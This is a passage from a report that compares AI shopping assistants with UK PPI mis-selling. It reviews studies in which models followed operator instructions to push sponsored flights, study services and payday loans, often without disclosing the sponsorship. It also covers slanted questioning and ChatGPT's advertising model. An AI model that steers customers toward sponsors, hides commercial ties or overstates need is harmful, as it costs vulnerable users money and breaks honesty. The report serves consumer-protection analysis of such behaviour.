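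The sponsored rate again rose with the customer's wealth. With GPT-3.5 and a 1% commission, it was 15% for a customer with $500, 71% for one with $5,000 and 93% for one with $200,000. Most of the rise came between $500 and $5,000, and the customer with $500 could afford neither flight. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few percentage points and did not always increase it.

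Maier and colleagues claim that their *α* for GPT-3.5, 0.81, matches the original 0.86, but the two figures are on different scales. Theirs is in log-odds and corresponds to a base rate of about 69%. The original must be a probability, because Wu and colleagues report an *α* of 1.00 for models that always chose the sponsored flight. Both base rates are therefore high, but they differ by about 17 percentage points.

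The percentages also depend on the judge, which for both teams was another language model that classified the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. In an early run, one judge used up its word allowance on reasoning before it gave a verdict, and the rate came out at 4.7%. The tests are good evidence that many models often favour the sponsor, but a difference of ten points is too small to rank two models.

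### Following an instruction

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, an article on the travel site View from the Wing, objects that the flight test shows only that models follow instructions, which people normally want them to do. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, and that a wealthy traveller might sensibly pay more to fly Emirates than British Airways.

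The point about quality has limited force because Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so the more expensive flight was not systematically on the better airline. The point about instructions is fair, since the models showed favouritism when the operator asked for it, and nothing in the test suggests that ChatGPT or Gemini steers travellers when no operator has asked it to. The customer also needed a flight anyway, so the harm was an inflated price rather than an overstated need.

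But the test does show that one polite sentence from an operator was enough to make some models favour the seller, without technical tricks or an order to lie. Employees given the same sentence might ask questions, or quietly ignore it for a customer who was obviously poor. Some models also held back in that way, but a business that disliked this could choose another model.

In a second flight test, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored airline. GPT-5.1 with reasoning still brought up the sponsored flight in about 94% of conversations, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight's price, length or stops. But on average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it in at least 95% of such replies, although it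 almost never described that flight as the better one.

The prompt contained no instruction to conceal anything. The customers hadn't asked about sponsorship either, as View from the Wing notes, but they had no reason to ask about a deal they didn't know existed. Most of the failings on the FSA's list for PPI were omissions of this kind. Omissions are also hard for an automated judge to score. When Maier and colleagues had three judges read the same replies, one found concealed sponsorship in 5% of them, and the other two found it in about a third.

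A stronger instruction produces more obvious selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books far more often than for others, a gap of 96 percentage points. They described the other books flatly or added caveats. Outright false claims were rare, but slightly more common for sponsored books. The descriptions hardly differed when the system placed sponsored books among the results without asking the model to persuade anyone, so the slant came from the instruction to persuade.

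### Study tools for a problem already solved

In the test closest to overstated need, a student asks for help with a maths problem that the model can solve without any other service. The system prompt contains an instruction to promote three study services, Chegg, Brainly and Photomath, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit".

All the models in Wu and colleagues' test tried to solve the problem themselves, so none withheld help to create demand. Many also recommended a study service. Grok 4.1 Fast did this in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Reasoning generally made promotion more likely, and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 13% to 74%.

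Rates varied more between models in the replication. IBM's granite-4.0-micro promoted a service in 1% of trials, while two of Google's Gemma models did so in 100%. The average across the ten open-weight models was 68%. GPT-3.5 promoted a service in 58% of trials and GPT-4o in 4%.

The objection that models merely follow instructions is much weaker here. The instruction makes promotion conditional on need, and a model that has just worked through the problem has good evidence that the student does not need to pay someone else for the answer. A model that followed the instruction exactly would usually not have mentioned Chegg. The models that promoted it anyway seem to have acted on the word "promote" and ignored the condition. PPI sellers did something similar when they gave every borrower the same printed statement that the policy met their needs.

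An operator could write a conditional instruction in good faith. For example, a retailer might tell its assistant to suggest a protection plan "where it would benefit the customer", and its lawyers might approve the wording. Some of these models would still suggest the plan to nearly everyone.

Still, a model can promote a service without overstating the need for it. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it named any of the three companies. That would include both "You can check your working with Photomath" and "you really need a Chegg subscription to pass", though only the second overstates the student's need. A mild suggestion could be reasonable, because a student who struggles with one problem may also have trouble with the next. Neither team reports how often the models named these services without being told to promote them, though the rate may not be zero for well-known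 brands.

A better test would vary how much the student needs the service. Researchers could compare how often a model promotes it to a student who made a slip in the last line and to one who has failed the course twice. If the rates are equal, the student's need does not affect the model's promotions. Two of the Gemma models already promoted the service in every trial, whatever the student's circumstances.

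### Payday lenders

Wu and colleagues used the same conditional instruction with two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash. Payday loans are very expensive short-term loans aimed at people who have trouble borrowing elsewhere. The users were a few hundred dollars short on the rent, needed insulin for a younger brother, or had just gambled away their savings.

Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of replies. Every other model in the test did so in at least 60%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% when they did little or no reasoning. In the replication, the ten open-weight models promoted payday lending in 958 of 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted it in all 200 of their trials.

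These people needed money, so the fault is recommending an unsuitable product to meet a real need. It resembles selling PPI to a borrower who was right to worry about losing their job but could not have claimed on the policy. Claude's near-zero rate shows that the instruction did not force a model to promote the loans. It left each model to assess whether a loan would benefit the user, and most models either got this wrong or did not assess it.

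The replication's count is probably somewhat too high. Maier and colleagues searched for the lenders' names and the phrases "payday loan", "payday lender" and "title loan", and did not exclude warnings. A reply that told the user to avoid payday loans, standard advice for someone short of rent, would have counted as promotion. They read 30 random replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 is too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 was a false positive, the true share of false positives could be nearly 10%. Removing that many would still leave about 860 promotions in 1,000.

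The newest models in the original study ranked differently from test to test. The flight column below gives each model's base rate when it reasoned before answering, in the version that stated the customer's wealth.

| Model | Sponsored flight | Study service | Payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 47% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 39% | 60% or more |
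| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 25% | 0–1% |

GPT-5.1 never pushed an unnecessary study service but readily promoted payday lenders, and Claude did roughly the reverse. A good result on one product therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model would sell another, such as appliance cover. Newer models have since replaced all four and may not share these rates.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what customers could do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message in the flight test and left the operator's instruction in place.

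| Customer's request | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The customer's request for a table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, and the result was nearly the same whichever judge was used. The request also reduced them much more than a system prompt from the operator telling the model to serve only the customer. With GPT-4o, the system prompt reduced the rate from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table reduced it to zero.

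In the same request, the customer told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. This clear rule may have helped more than the table, because it left the model little freedom to favour any seller. The instruction worked nearly as well without a table, and Maier and colleagues did not test a table alone.

Customers can state such a rule for flights because they know they want a cheap one. A rule for warranties is harder to state, because "pick the cheapest" might get them the cheapest plan when they would be better off without one. A useful request would have to ask for the failure rate, the cost of a repair and the total price of the cover, and then whether someone with their savings should buy it. The customers most likely to overpay are not the ones who know to ask all that. Someone who needs money for insulin today is also unlikely to ask for a table of lenders, and Maier and colleagues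 accept that neither better-informed users nor comparison websites would solve the payday problem.

### Steering through the question

An assistant can also favour a seller through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, isolated this effect by splitting the job between two models. The first wrote a single question for a simulated customer, who answered truthfully. The second made the recommendation. It was given the products and the customer's answer, but was not told which product was sponsored.

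One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones. Pair A is better on one quality, say sound, and pair B is more comfortable. Their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A customer who cares mostly about sound, a little about comfort and hardly at all about batteries will honestly answer "comfort". The recommender then chooses B, although A would suit this customer much better. Every statement in the conversation is true, and the recommendation follows from the customer's answer.

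Li compared three instructions to the model that wrote the questions, over 40 cases. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. A mild commercial instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale but told the model to remain helpful, changed nothing, and in 39 of the 40 cases the model still asked about both qualities that mattered. An explicit instruction to ask about the sponsor's strong point and leave out the rival's raised the sponsored product's share to 70%, making 12 customers worse off and none better off.

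PPI sellers got a similar result by not asking about customers' work or health. But an investigator can see from a script that a question is missing, whereas the answer to a slanted question looks like a record of the customer's needs. A retailer's assistant might ask "Would you rather be covered, or deal with repairs yourself?" and never ask whether the customer could pay £300 from savings. If the customer complained, the retailer could point to the customer's honest answer, as the firm did in Mrs D's PPI case. That defence might succeed unless the ombudsman looked at how the retailer had chosen the question.

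Automated checks can miss the problem for the same reason. A judge model reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the visible evidence, including five that left the customer markedly worse off. When the judge assessed whether the assistant's question had covered the real trade-off, it marked all 20 as failures. An auditor therefore needs a list of what the assistant should have asked as well as the transcript.

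This experiment is small and artificial. Li invented the preferences, all the products follow one numerical template, and the harm appeared only after an explicit order to mislead by omission. The experiment shows that the method works if an operator chooses to use it. The mild instruction did not work, which is somewhat encouraging, particularly as the model that wrote the questions, GPT-6 Sol, is newer than any in the flight tests. But asking a question differs from recommending a flight, so the result does not show that newer models resist sponsorship in general.

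### The party an assistant works for

An operator can influence an assistant by giving it a role as well as by naming a sponsor. As Li describes, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the party a shopping agent acts for, and their conclusion is in their title, *Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*. If they are right, the instruction "you are this shop's sales assistant" could bias the advice even in a prompt that an investigator would consider harmless.

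The replication of the flight test offers some support. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser instead of the booking site's assistant more than halved the sponsored rate, even though the list of sponsors stayed the same. The effect varied widely by model, with Qwen3.5-9B's rate falling from 81% to 4% and gemma-4-E4B's staying at about 45%. Asking for a new role was still the weakest of the four requests, so the role probably explains only part of the favouritism, and the named sponsors explain the rest.

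Deleting the line about sponsors is therefore not a full control, so the comparison should also include the same model working for the customer and the same model with no stated employer.

### Influence from listings and shop layouts

Models can favour a seller even when their instructions are neutral, because the seller writes the product description. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this influence in money. They showed a model two nearly identical products, added one sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

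With GPT-4o, the phrase "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price about 20% higher on headphones. "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair, and "Only a few left in stock" less than 2%. The result most relevant to insurance is that GPT-4o would accept a price about 22% higher for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although both give the same fact. A warranty seller could present a failure rate in the same two ways. The two wordings made no difference with Llama 3.3 70B, and the expert recommendation offset under 2% with Claude Sonnet, so a sentence that influences one shop's assistant may have little effect on another's.

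These figures reflect both the sentence's influence on the model and the model's sensitivity to price. Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time when the price gap was 10%, so almost any sentence would appear valuable when tested on it. The models are also fairly old, and the test used only six pairs of products for headphones and six for coffee machines.

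A shop's sales techniques can affect what newer models buy for a user, even when the models have no instruction to favour anyone. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and gave agents requests that exactly one product satisfied best. In plain versions of the shops, agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time. When the shops used sponsored placement, late fees, preselected add-ons and five other common sales techniques, the agents bought it 17.3% of the time. Many of the other purchases still met the user's firm requirements, so choosing the best product is a stricter standard than avoiding a bad buy.

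The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, fell from 91% to 54% when it used little reasoning. Tests of single techniques in the general retail shop partly explain the drop. Sponsored placement alone reduced the model's success rate there from 100% to 63%, and revealing part of the price late reduced it to 83%. Preselected add-ons, the technique closest to PPI, lowered it by no more than ten percentage points. With more reasoning, the model chose correctly 90% of the time in that shop, even with all eight techniques in use.

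That resilience disappeared when the shop grew to more than 2,000 products. GPT-5.6 Sol, still using a lot of reasoning, failed to make the best purchase in any of 50 attempts, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages of results. Its success rate rose to 80% when the researchers made it identify the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before paying. With the same help, the weaker Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in only about 4% of attempts in the smaller shop.

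## How shoppers respond to assistants, and what deployed assistants recommend

A model that favours a sponsor harms customers only if they act on its advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which 2,012 people chose an e-book, provides the best measurement of how often they do. Much less is known about the assistants already in public use. Researchers and consumer groups have tested what ChatGPT, Gemini and their rivals recommend, but have asked them few questions about insurance.

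### Choosing an e-book with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran two preregistered experiments in early 2026. They recruited Americans who read e-books every week and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so those books were no better on average than the rest.

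One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. For some participants, it showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the rest, it was told to persuade them to choose the sponsored book.

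| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored book shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Shoppers did so 22.4% of the time with the search page and 26.8% with a neutral assistant, a difference that could be chance. The rate more than doubled when the assistant was instructed to persuade them. The five models in this experiment did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people, although models had differed widely when Wu and colleagues asked them to favour certain airlines.

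### More sponsored books, but no more demand for books

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that people who talked to an assistant would keep their books more often, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, even when the assistant was trying to persuade.

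With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of five percentage points, though probably not one of 15. Suppose 35% of participants keep their book, whether or not it is sponsored. Of every 100 people, about eight then keep a sponsored book if they used the search page, and about 21 if the assistant persuaded them. The sponsors sell more at the expense of other publishers, but the total stays at 35 books.

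The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can steer people between products, but not that it can make people want a product they would otherwise have gone without, as PPI sellers did with borrowers who had no use for the policy. The experiment could hardly have shown this, because everyone in it already read e-books regularly and had to pick one. Similarly, in the FCA's add-on experiment, revealing insurance late raised the price people paid but not the share who bought it.

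Salvi and colleagues interpret the steady keep rate as a sign that the models genuinely convinced people to want the books they chose. But about two-thirds of participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much. Participants may not have cared much which book they got, particularly as the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites and the assistant offered only books that matched their request. Buying a needless warranty is different, because the buyer ends up with something they don't need rather than another good product.

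The models' methods might still work for warranties. The assistant's most effective technique seems to have been casting doubt on the alternatives. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant attached more caveats to the other books than to the sponsored one, or described the others in a few flat words. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. With a warranty, the main alternative is to go without, so the same technique would mean saying something like "you could skip it, but repairs can get expensive", which would exaggerate the customer's need. Testing whether this sells more warranties would require an experiment in which people could decline the product from the start.

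### Labels and warnings

The "Sponsored" labels had at most a modest effect. Participants in the labelled group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and they saw the labels throughout. They chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than people who saw neither the notice nor the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points. Even at 12 points, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

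When the persuasion was unlabelled, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named as promoted were in fact sponsored. Multiplying the two figures gives a detection score of 17.9%. When the assistant was instructed to hide its intent, only 14.6% reported any bias. It hid its intent by toning down its sales talk, which also made it less persuasive.

A score of 35.1% seems low for people who could see the labels. The wording of the question may partly explain it, since people were asked whether they had perceived bias, and some may not have thought of an openly sponsored book as biased. But other evidence suggests that the labels told people too little, because some who had seen them changed their minds once they learned what the assistant had been doing. When the researchers explained the experiment and let everybody reconsider, the share keeping their book fell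 by about five points in the labelled group, as much as in the groups that had seen no label. It fell by only 1.2 points among people who had used the search page.

People recognise a commercial motive more easily when they have something to compare the answer with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants read pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. They readily objected to apparent bias or a commercial agenda. They were worse at spotting flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which they often took for normal chatbot behaviour, and a minority preferred some manipulative replies because they were comforting or convenient. A shopper normally has no neutral reply for comparison, and might easily mistake a friendly "I'd add the cover, just for peace of mind" for ordinary politeness.

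People also dislike advertising inside answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 48 people in which 31 called it unacceptable and two called it acceptable. Many feared that they would trust a hidden advertisement without noticing it. An earlier user study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), suggests that this fear is reasonable. In that study, GPT-4o could subtly influence participants with ads blended into its answers while leaving them with a good opinion of the products.

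### What ChatGPT and Google recommend to the public

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the assistant's instructions. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined the assistants that consumers actually use. They took 117 questions about physical products from real chatbot conversations and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search each question three times. Google Search sometimes shows an AI Overview above its results.

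ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of the replies that recommended a product or brand. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called something the "best" in 73% of such replies, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. The ombudsman counted a written recommendation on a PPI web page as advice, and "my pick" is at least as personal. Customers can't judge whether advice is good from its tone, but a personal tone may make the advice harder to ignore.

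It also suggests more certainty than ChatGPT's behaviour justifies. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question, on average only 18% of all the products named in the two replies appeared in both. Two lists of five products with that overlap would share one or two. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, one reply is poor evidence of what an assistant generally recommends, and an ombudsman who repeated a customer's question might well get different advice.

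More encouragingly, 82% of ChatGPT's replies that recommended products also asked the customer a question, as did 94% of Gemini's and 97% of those in AI Overviews. PPI sellers often failed to ask anything. But the assistants asked in the same message that named the products, so they made the recommendation before the customer could answer. The count also covers any question, whether or not it was about the customer's needs.

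Researchers often run laboratory tests on a model through its API, the connection software developers use, because it gives them more control. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent ChatGPT's website and its API the same question a fraction of a second apart, the two shared on average only 12% of the websites they cited, and in 61% of cases they shared none. The study compared sources rather than advice, and the website and API may have been running different models. Even so, a retailer could not safely assume that an API test shows what its customers see.

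### Insurance and money questions

One answer in a test by Which? overstated the need for insurance. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools 40 common consumer questions, including "Do I need travel insurance?" ChatGPT answered that it was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. The requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need.

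In this case, a deployed assistant overstated the need for insurance, like the PPI sellers who told borrowers that optional cover was compulsory. Nothing suggests that a seller caused this. ChatGPT did not yet carry advertising, and it may have applied the rule for visa holders to everybody. The harm is also doubtful, since travel insurance is often worth having. But a customer who believes the law requires it has less reason to ask whether a particular policy is any good.

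The same tests produced a clearer example of a needless purchase. When asked how to check a tax code and claim a refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to firms that charge high fees for this, alongside the free government service. The links helped those firms, but the tools probably included them because they had found the firms' websites.

In a later test, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to five chatbots. Asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini said insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. That is American practice, and UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who relied on the chatbots' answer might not declare an illness from a year ago, pay for the policy, and then have a claim refused. This would be much like selling PPI to somebody who could never claim on it, even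 though the assistant had not exaggerated any risk.

Which? had not told the chatbots that it was asking from the UK, though some of them did request missing information in response to other questions. When Which? asked how much a person could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity requested both salary and deposit.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results with ChatGPT's search function switched on. Both points are reasonable. Which? was also scoring qualities such as accuracy and clarity, so ChatGPT's overall score of 60% in the later test does not measure how often it recommends things people don't need. The tests do show that such errors happen, and they probably matter, because in a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults, about half said they used AI to search for information, and 47% of those trusted the results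 to a great or reasonable extent.

### A vendor looks for sales talk

Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, argues that general assistants behave like advisers rather than salespeople. He wrote the study for Aiso, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, and uses it to promote specialist sales agents, so he is not a neutral judge of whether ordinary assistants are bad at selling. He does say, however, that their reluctance to sell can be good for buyers.

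Tannenbaum searched the first replies to 279 apparent requests for buying advice, from conversations held between 2023 and 2025. He found recommendation phrases in 63 replies and qualifications such as "it depends" in 109, but no phrases like "add to cart", "start a trial" or "request a quote" in any of them. In newer answers from GPT-5.4, such phrases never appeared when the question asked for a recommendation, but they appeared 9.5% of the time when the question itself used words like "buy" or "book".

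The figures are believable but are weak evidence about overstated need. A general chatbot usually has no shopping cart, so it has no reason to use most of those phrases. The word lists would also miss the sentences that matter most here, such as "It's worth having the protection plan, just in case," which contains no transaction phrase and might not even count as a recommendation. The mis-selling of PPI depended more on what customers heard about the policy before the sale than on closing the sale.

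Tannenbaum also tested GPT-5-nano, a small model, on the same invented products, instructing it to act either as a general assistant or as a responsible sales representative. Five scenarios produced usable answers from both. The sales representative proposed a next step in all five and the general assistant in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each clearly chose the right product in only three. Instructions to sell may make a model pushier without making it better at matching products to people, but much larger experiments would have to confirm this.

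### How assistants earn money from recommendations

Lenders' reasons for overselling PPI are well documented. The companies behind assistants also have incentives to oversell, though most of these incentives are weaker and several are only months old.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to American adults on its free and low-cost Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. It labels the ads, separates them from ChatGPT's answers and promises that they do not influence those answers. The ads reached the UK in August. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, by October they were running in 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers were using the platform.

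Advertisers pay per view or per click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). They bid in an auction that gives weight to each ad's relevance to the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model helps select the ad by inferring the user's intentions from several messages. Google's existing search and shopping ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews.

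OpenAI therefore earns nothing extra when a user buys a policy, and it has no direct reason to make ChatGPT exaggerate the need for one. An ad auction can still favour poor-value cover. Suppose two insurers each charge £60, and one expects to pay £15 in claims and the other £42. The first has £45 left for advertising, costs and profit, and the second has £18. If their ads are equally relevant, the insurer offering the worse deal can afford to bid more.

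It is harder to establish whether the answers are independent of the ads. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, another vendor's study, found ads on 12,974 of 50,006 commercial searches. In 96% of placements, ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser as a source. That fits OpenAI's promise, but it does not show whether an ad changes the wording of an answer. Researchers could test this by comparing answers to the same question with and without ads, provided that the same model wrote both.

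OpenAI says that the independence of its answers will never change, but it has already changed its rules on which ads to accept. In its February test, it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. SE Ranking found ads on 29% of healthcare prompts.

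Comparison sites are among the businesses that advertise in ChatGPT. One of them, BestMoney, accounted for at least 13.6% of the ads in SE Ranking's data. ChatGPT ads already bring BestMoney's owner more than 1% of its finance conversions (visits that end in the action the advertiser wanted), according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*. Comparison sites commonly earn referral fees, so a user who clicks one of their ads may go straight from ChatGPT to a recommendation that earns the site a commission.

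For a while, OpenAI took a share of sales. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy products without leaving the chat. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported that merchants would pay OpenAI a small fee on each purchase. For merchants using Shopify, the fee was 4%, starting in late January 2026, according to eCommerceNews. In March, OpenAI said the first version had not been flexible enough and shifted its focus to helping people find products, as TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reported. Payment was moving to merchants' websites or to their apps inside ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

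### Hidden commissions in agents' tools

Some of the outside tools that AI agents use also earn commission. An agent asked to find a laptop may call a shopping tool, read the results and pass on a recommendation. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for paid content in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They found evidence of ads on only 579 of 101,363 publicly accessible servers.

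When ads appeared, the tool's own operator had often inserted them, mostly as affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when they lead to a sale. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label. When Pouryousef and colleagues changed a query to show an intention to buy, or otherwise narrowed it, many tools returned different ads, but the labelling stayed the same.

The model receives these links before it writes its answer, so whether the user finds out about the commission depends on what the answer includes. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often models disclose the commission. An affiliate link also does not show that the commission altered the recommendation, because an operator can add one to a product it would have listed anyway.

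| Income | What triggers payment | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads | A view or click | OpenAI |
| Instant Checkout, before OpenAI scaled it back | A sale (4% for Shopify merchants) | OpenAI |
| Affiliate links in agents' tools | Usually a sale | The tool's operator |
| PPI on store cards | A sale (about two-thirds to three-quarters of the premium) | The lender |

Affiliate links are the closest of these to a PPI commission, because the person who chooses what to list profits from the sale, often without the customer knowing. The checkout fee also depended on a sale, but at 4% it would have been only £2.40 on a £60 warranty, whereas a store card lender would have kept between £40 and £45. A £600 laptop would have earned OpenAI ten times as much as the warranty, so the fee gave it little reason to care about the warranty in particular.

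A seller that runs its own assistant has a stronger motive than any of these companies. An electronics retailer or insurer that sells cover through its own chatbot, or through its app inside ChatGPT, can write the instructions and keep the whole margin. A lender selling PPI was in almost exactly the same position. OpenAI's promise about its own answers would not apply to a retailer's chatbot.

### The missing audit of add-on cover

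None of these audits or consumer tests measured how often deployed assistants recommend add-on cover to people who do not need it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked only about physical products. Which? asked a few questions about insurance, but not whether a customer with £2,000 in savings should buy a £60 warranty. Both tested general assistants, so they provide no evidence about chatbots run by companies with more to gain from selling an add-on, such as retailers, airlines and banks.

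The usual method of auditing would probably miss the problem even on a retailer's website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues started a new session for each chatbot request, sent one question and recorded the reply. But PPI sellers brought up the insurance once the customer was already arranging a loan, and an assistant may likewise mention a protection plan only after the customer has picked a laptop. An auditor has to go through the whole purchase to see that, as the FSA's mystery shoppers did with loans.

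The auditor would also have to repeat this many times, because the assistants' answers vary widely. Which? asked each tool each question once. Even if an assistant gave all 60 well-off customers in a test sound advice about a poor-value warranty, it could still be wrong nearly 5% of the time.

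## How PPI mis-selling was detected and compensated

Consumer groups were warning about PPI by 2002, but the rules that produced most of the compensation did not take effect until December 2010. Banks challenged them in court until the following spring, and by then PPI sales had nearly ended. According to the Financial Services Authority, two-thirds of PPI sales took place before it began regulating insurance sales in January 2005. If that share and the Financial Conduct Authority's later totals are right, lenders sold another 17 million to 21 million policies after a regulator had the power to intervene.

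### A slow sequence of warnings

| Date | Signal or action |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | The Consumers' Association publishes its mystery shopping |
| January and May 2003 | A government task force on debt and Citizens Advice each report problems with PPI |
| January 2005 | The FSA begins regulating insurance sales |
| September 2005 | Citizens Advice makes its super-complaint |
| November 2005 | The FSA publishes its first review, based on firm visits and mystery shopping |
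| February 2007 | The OFT refers the market to the Competition Commission |
| Spring 2008 | The FSA writes to 22 financial groups about how they handle PPI complaints |
| January 2009 | The Competition Commission publishes its final report |
| September 2009 | The FSA first proposes detailed complaint rules |
| August 2010 | The FSA publishes the final rules, having taken 24 enforcement actions |
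| December 2010 | The rules take effect |
| April 2011 | The High Court rejects the banks' challenge |

The first part of the delay occurred because the FSA did not yet have the legal power to act. It knew about the reports of 2002 and 2003, and by 2004 it had made PPI a priority for when its new powers began. It then gathered evidence quickly, publishing its first mystery shopping results ten months after it took over and about two months after the super-complaint.

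The FSA was much slower to act on problems with PPI sales than to find them. For several years it told the industry to improve and disciplined firms one at a time. By August 2010 its 24 enforcement actions had produced fines totalling £12.6 million, an average of £525,000 each. The Competition Commission estimated that the 12 largest distributors made £1.4 billion in excess profits in 2006, or £12.6 million every three and a quarter days. A fine of £525,000 was unlikely to deter a large bank.

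Complaints about PPI arrived later than the undercover evidence, and they looked less serious than they were because firms rejected most of them. When customers took those rejections to the ombudsman between January and September 2009, it overturned an average of 87% of them, in a sample of firms covering over 80% of the market. The rate ranged from 33% at one firm to 99% at another. The FSA also read 131 complaint files from four firms and judged that the firms had handled 52 unsatisfactorily.

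The FSA lost more time by letting the industry try to write its own guidance on complaints. It proposed rules only when trade bodies could not agree on the details or on an approach strong enough to satisfy the FSA, and it then consulted twice.

Some sellers may also have warned the regulator. Loan brokers told the Financial Services Authority (FSA) that they had written to it with concerns about the single-premium policies lenders required them to sell, and had received no reply. They also said that lenders set sales targets and threatened to withdraw business from brokers who missed them. The FSA answered that brokers were responsible for their own sales whatever a supervisor had or hadn't said to them, and that they could sue the lenders if they felt unduly pressured. This response settled who should compensate customers but did not explain why the brokers had received no reply.

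### How firms had to decide complaints

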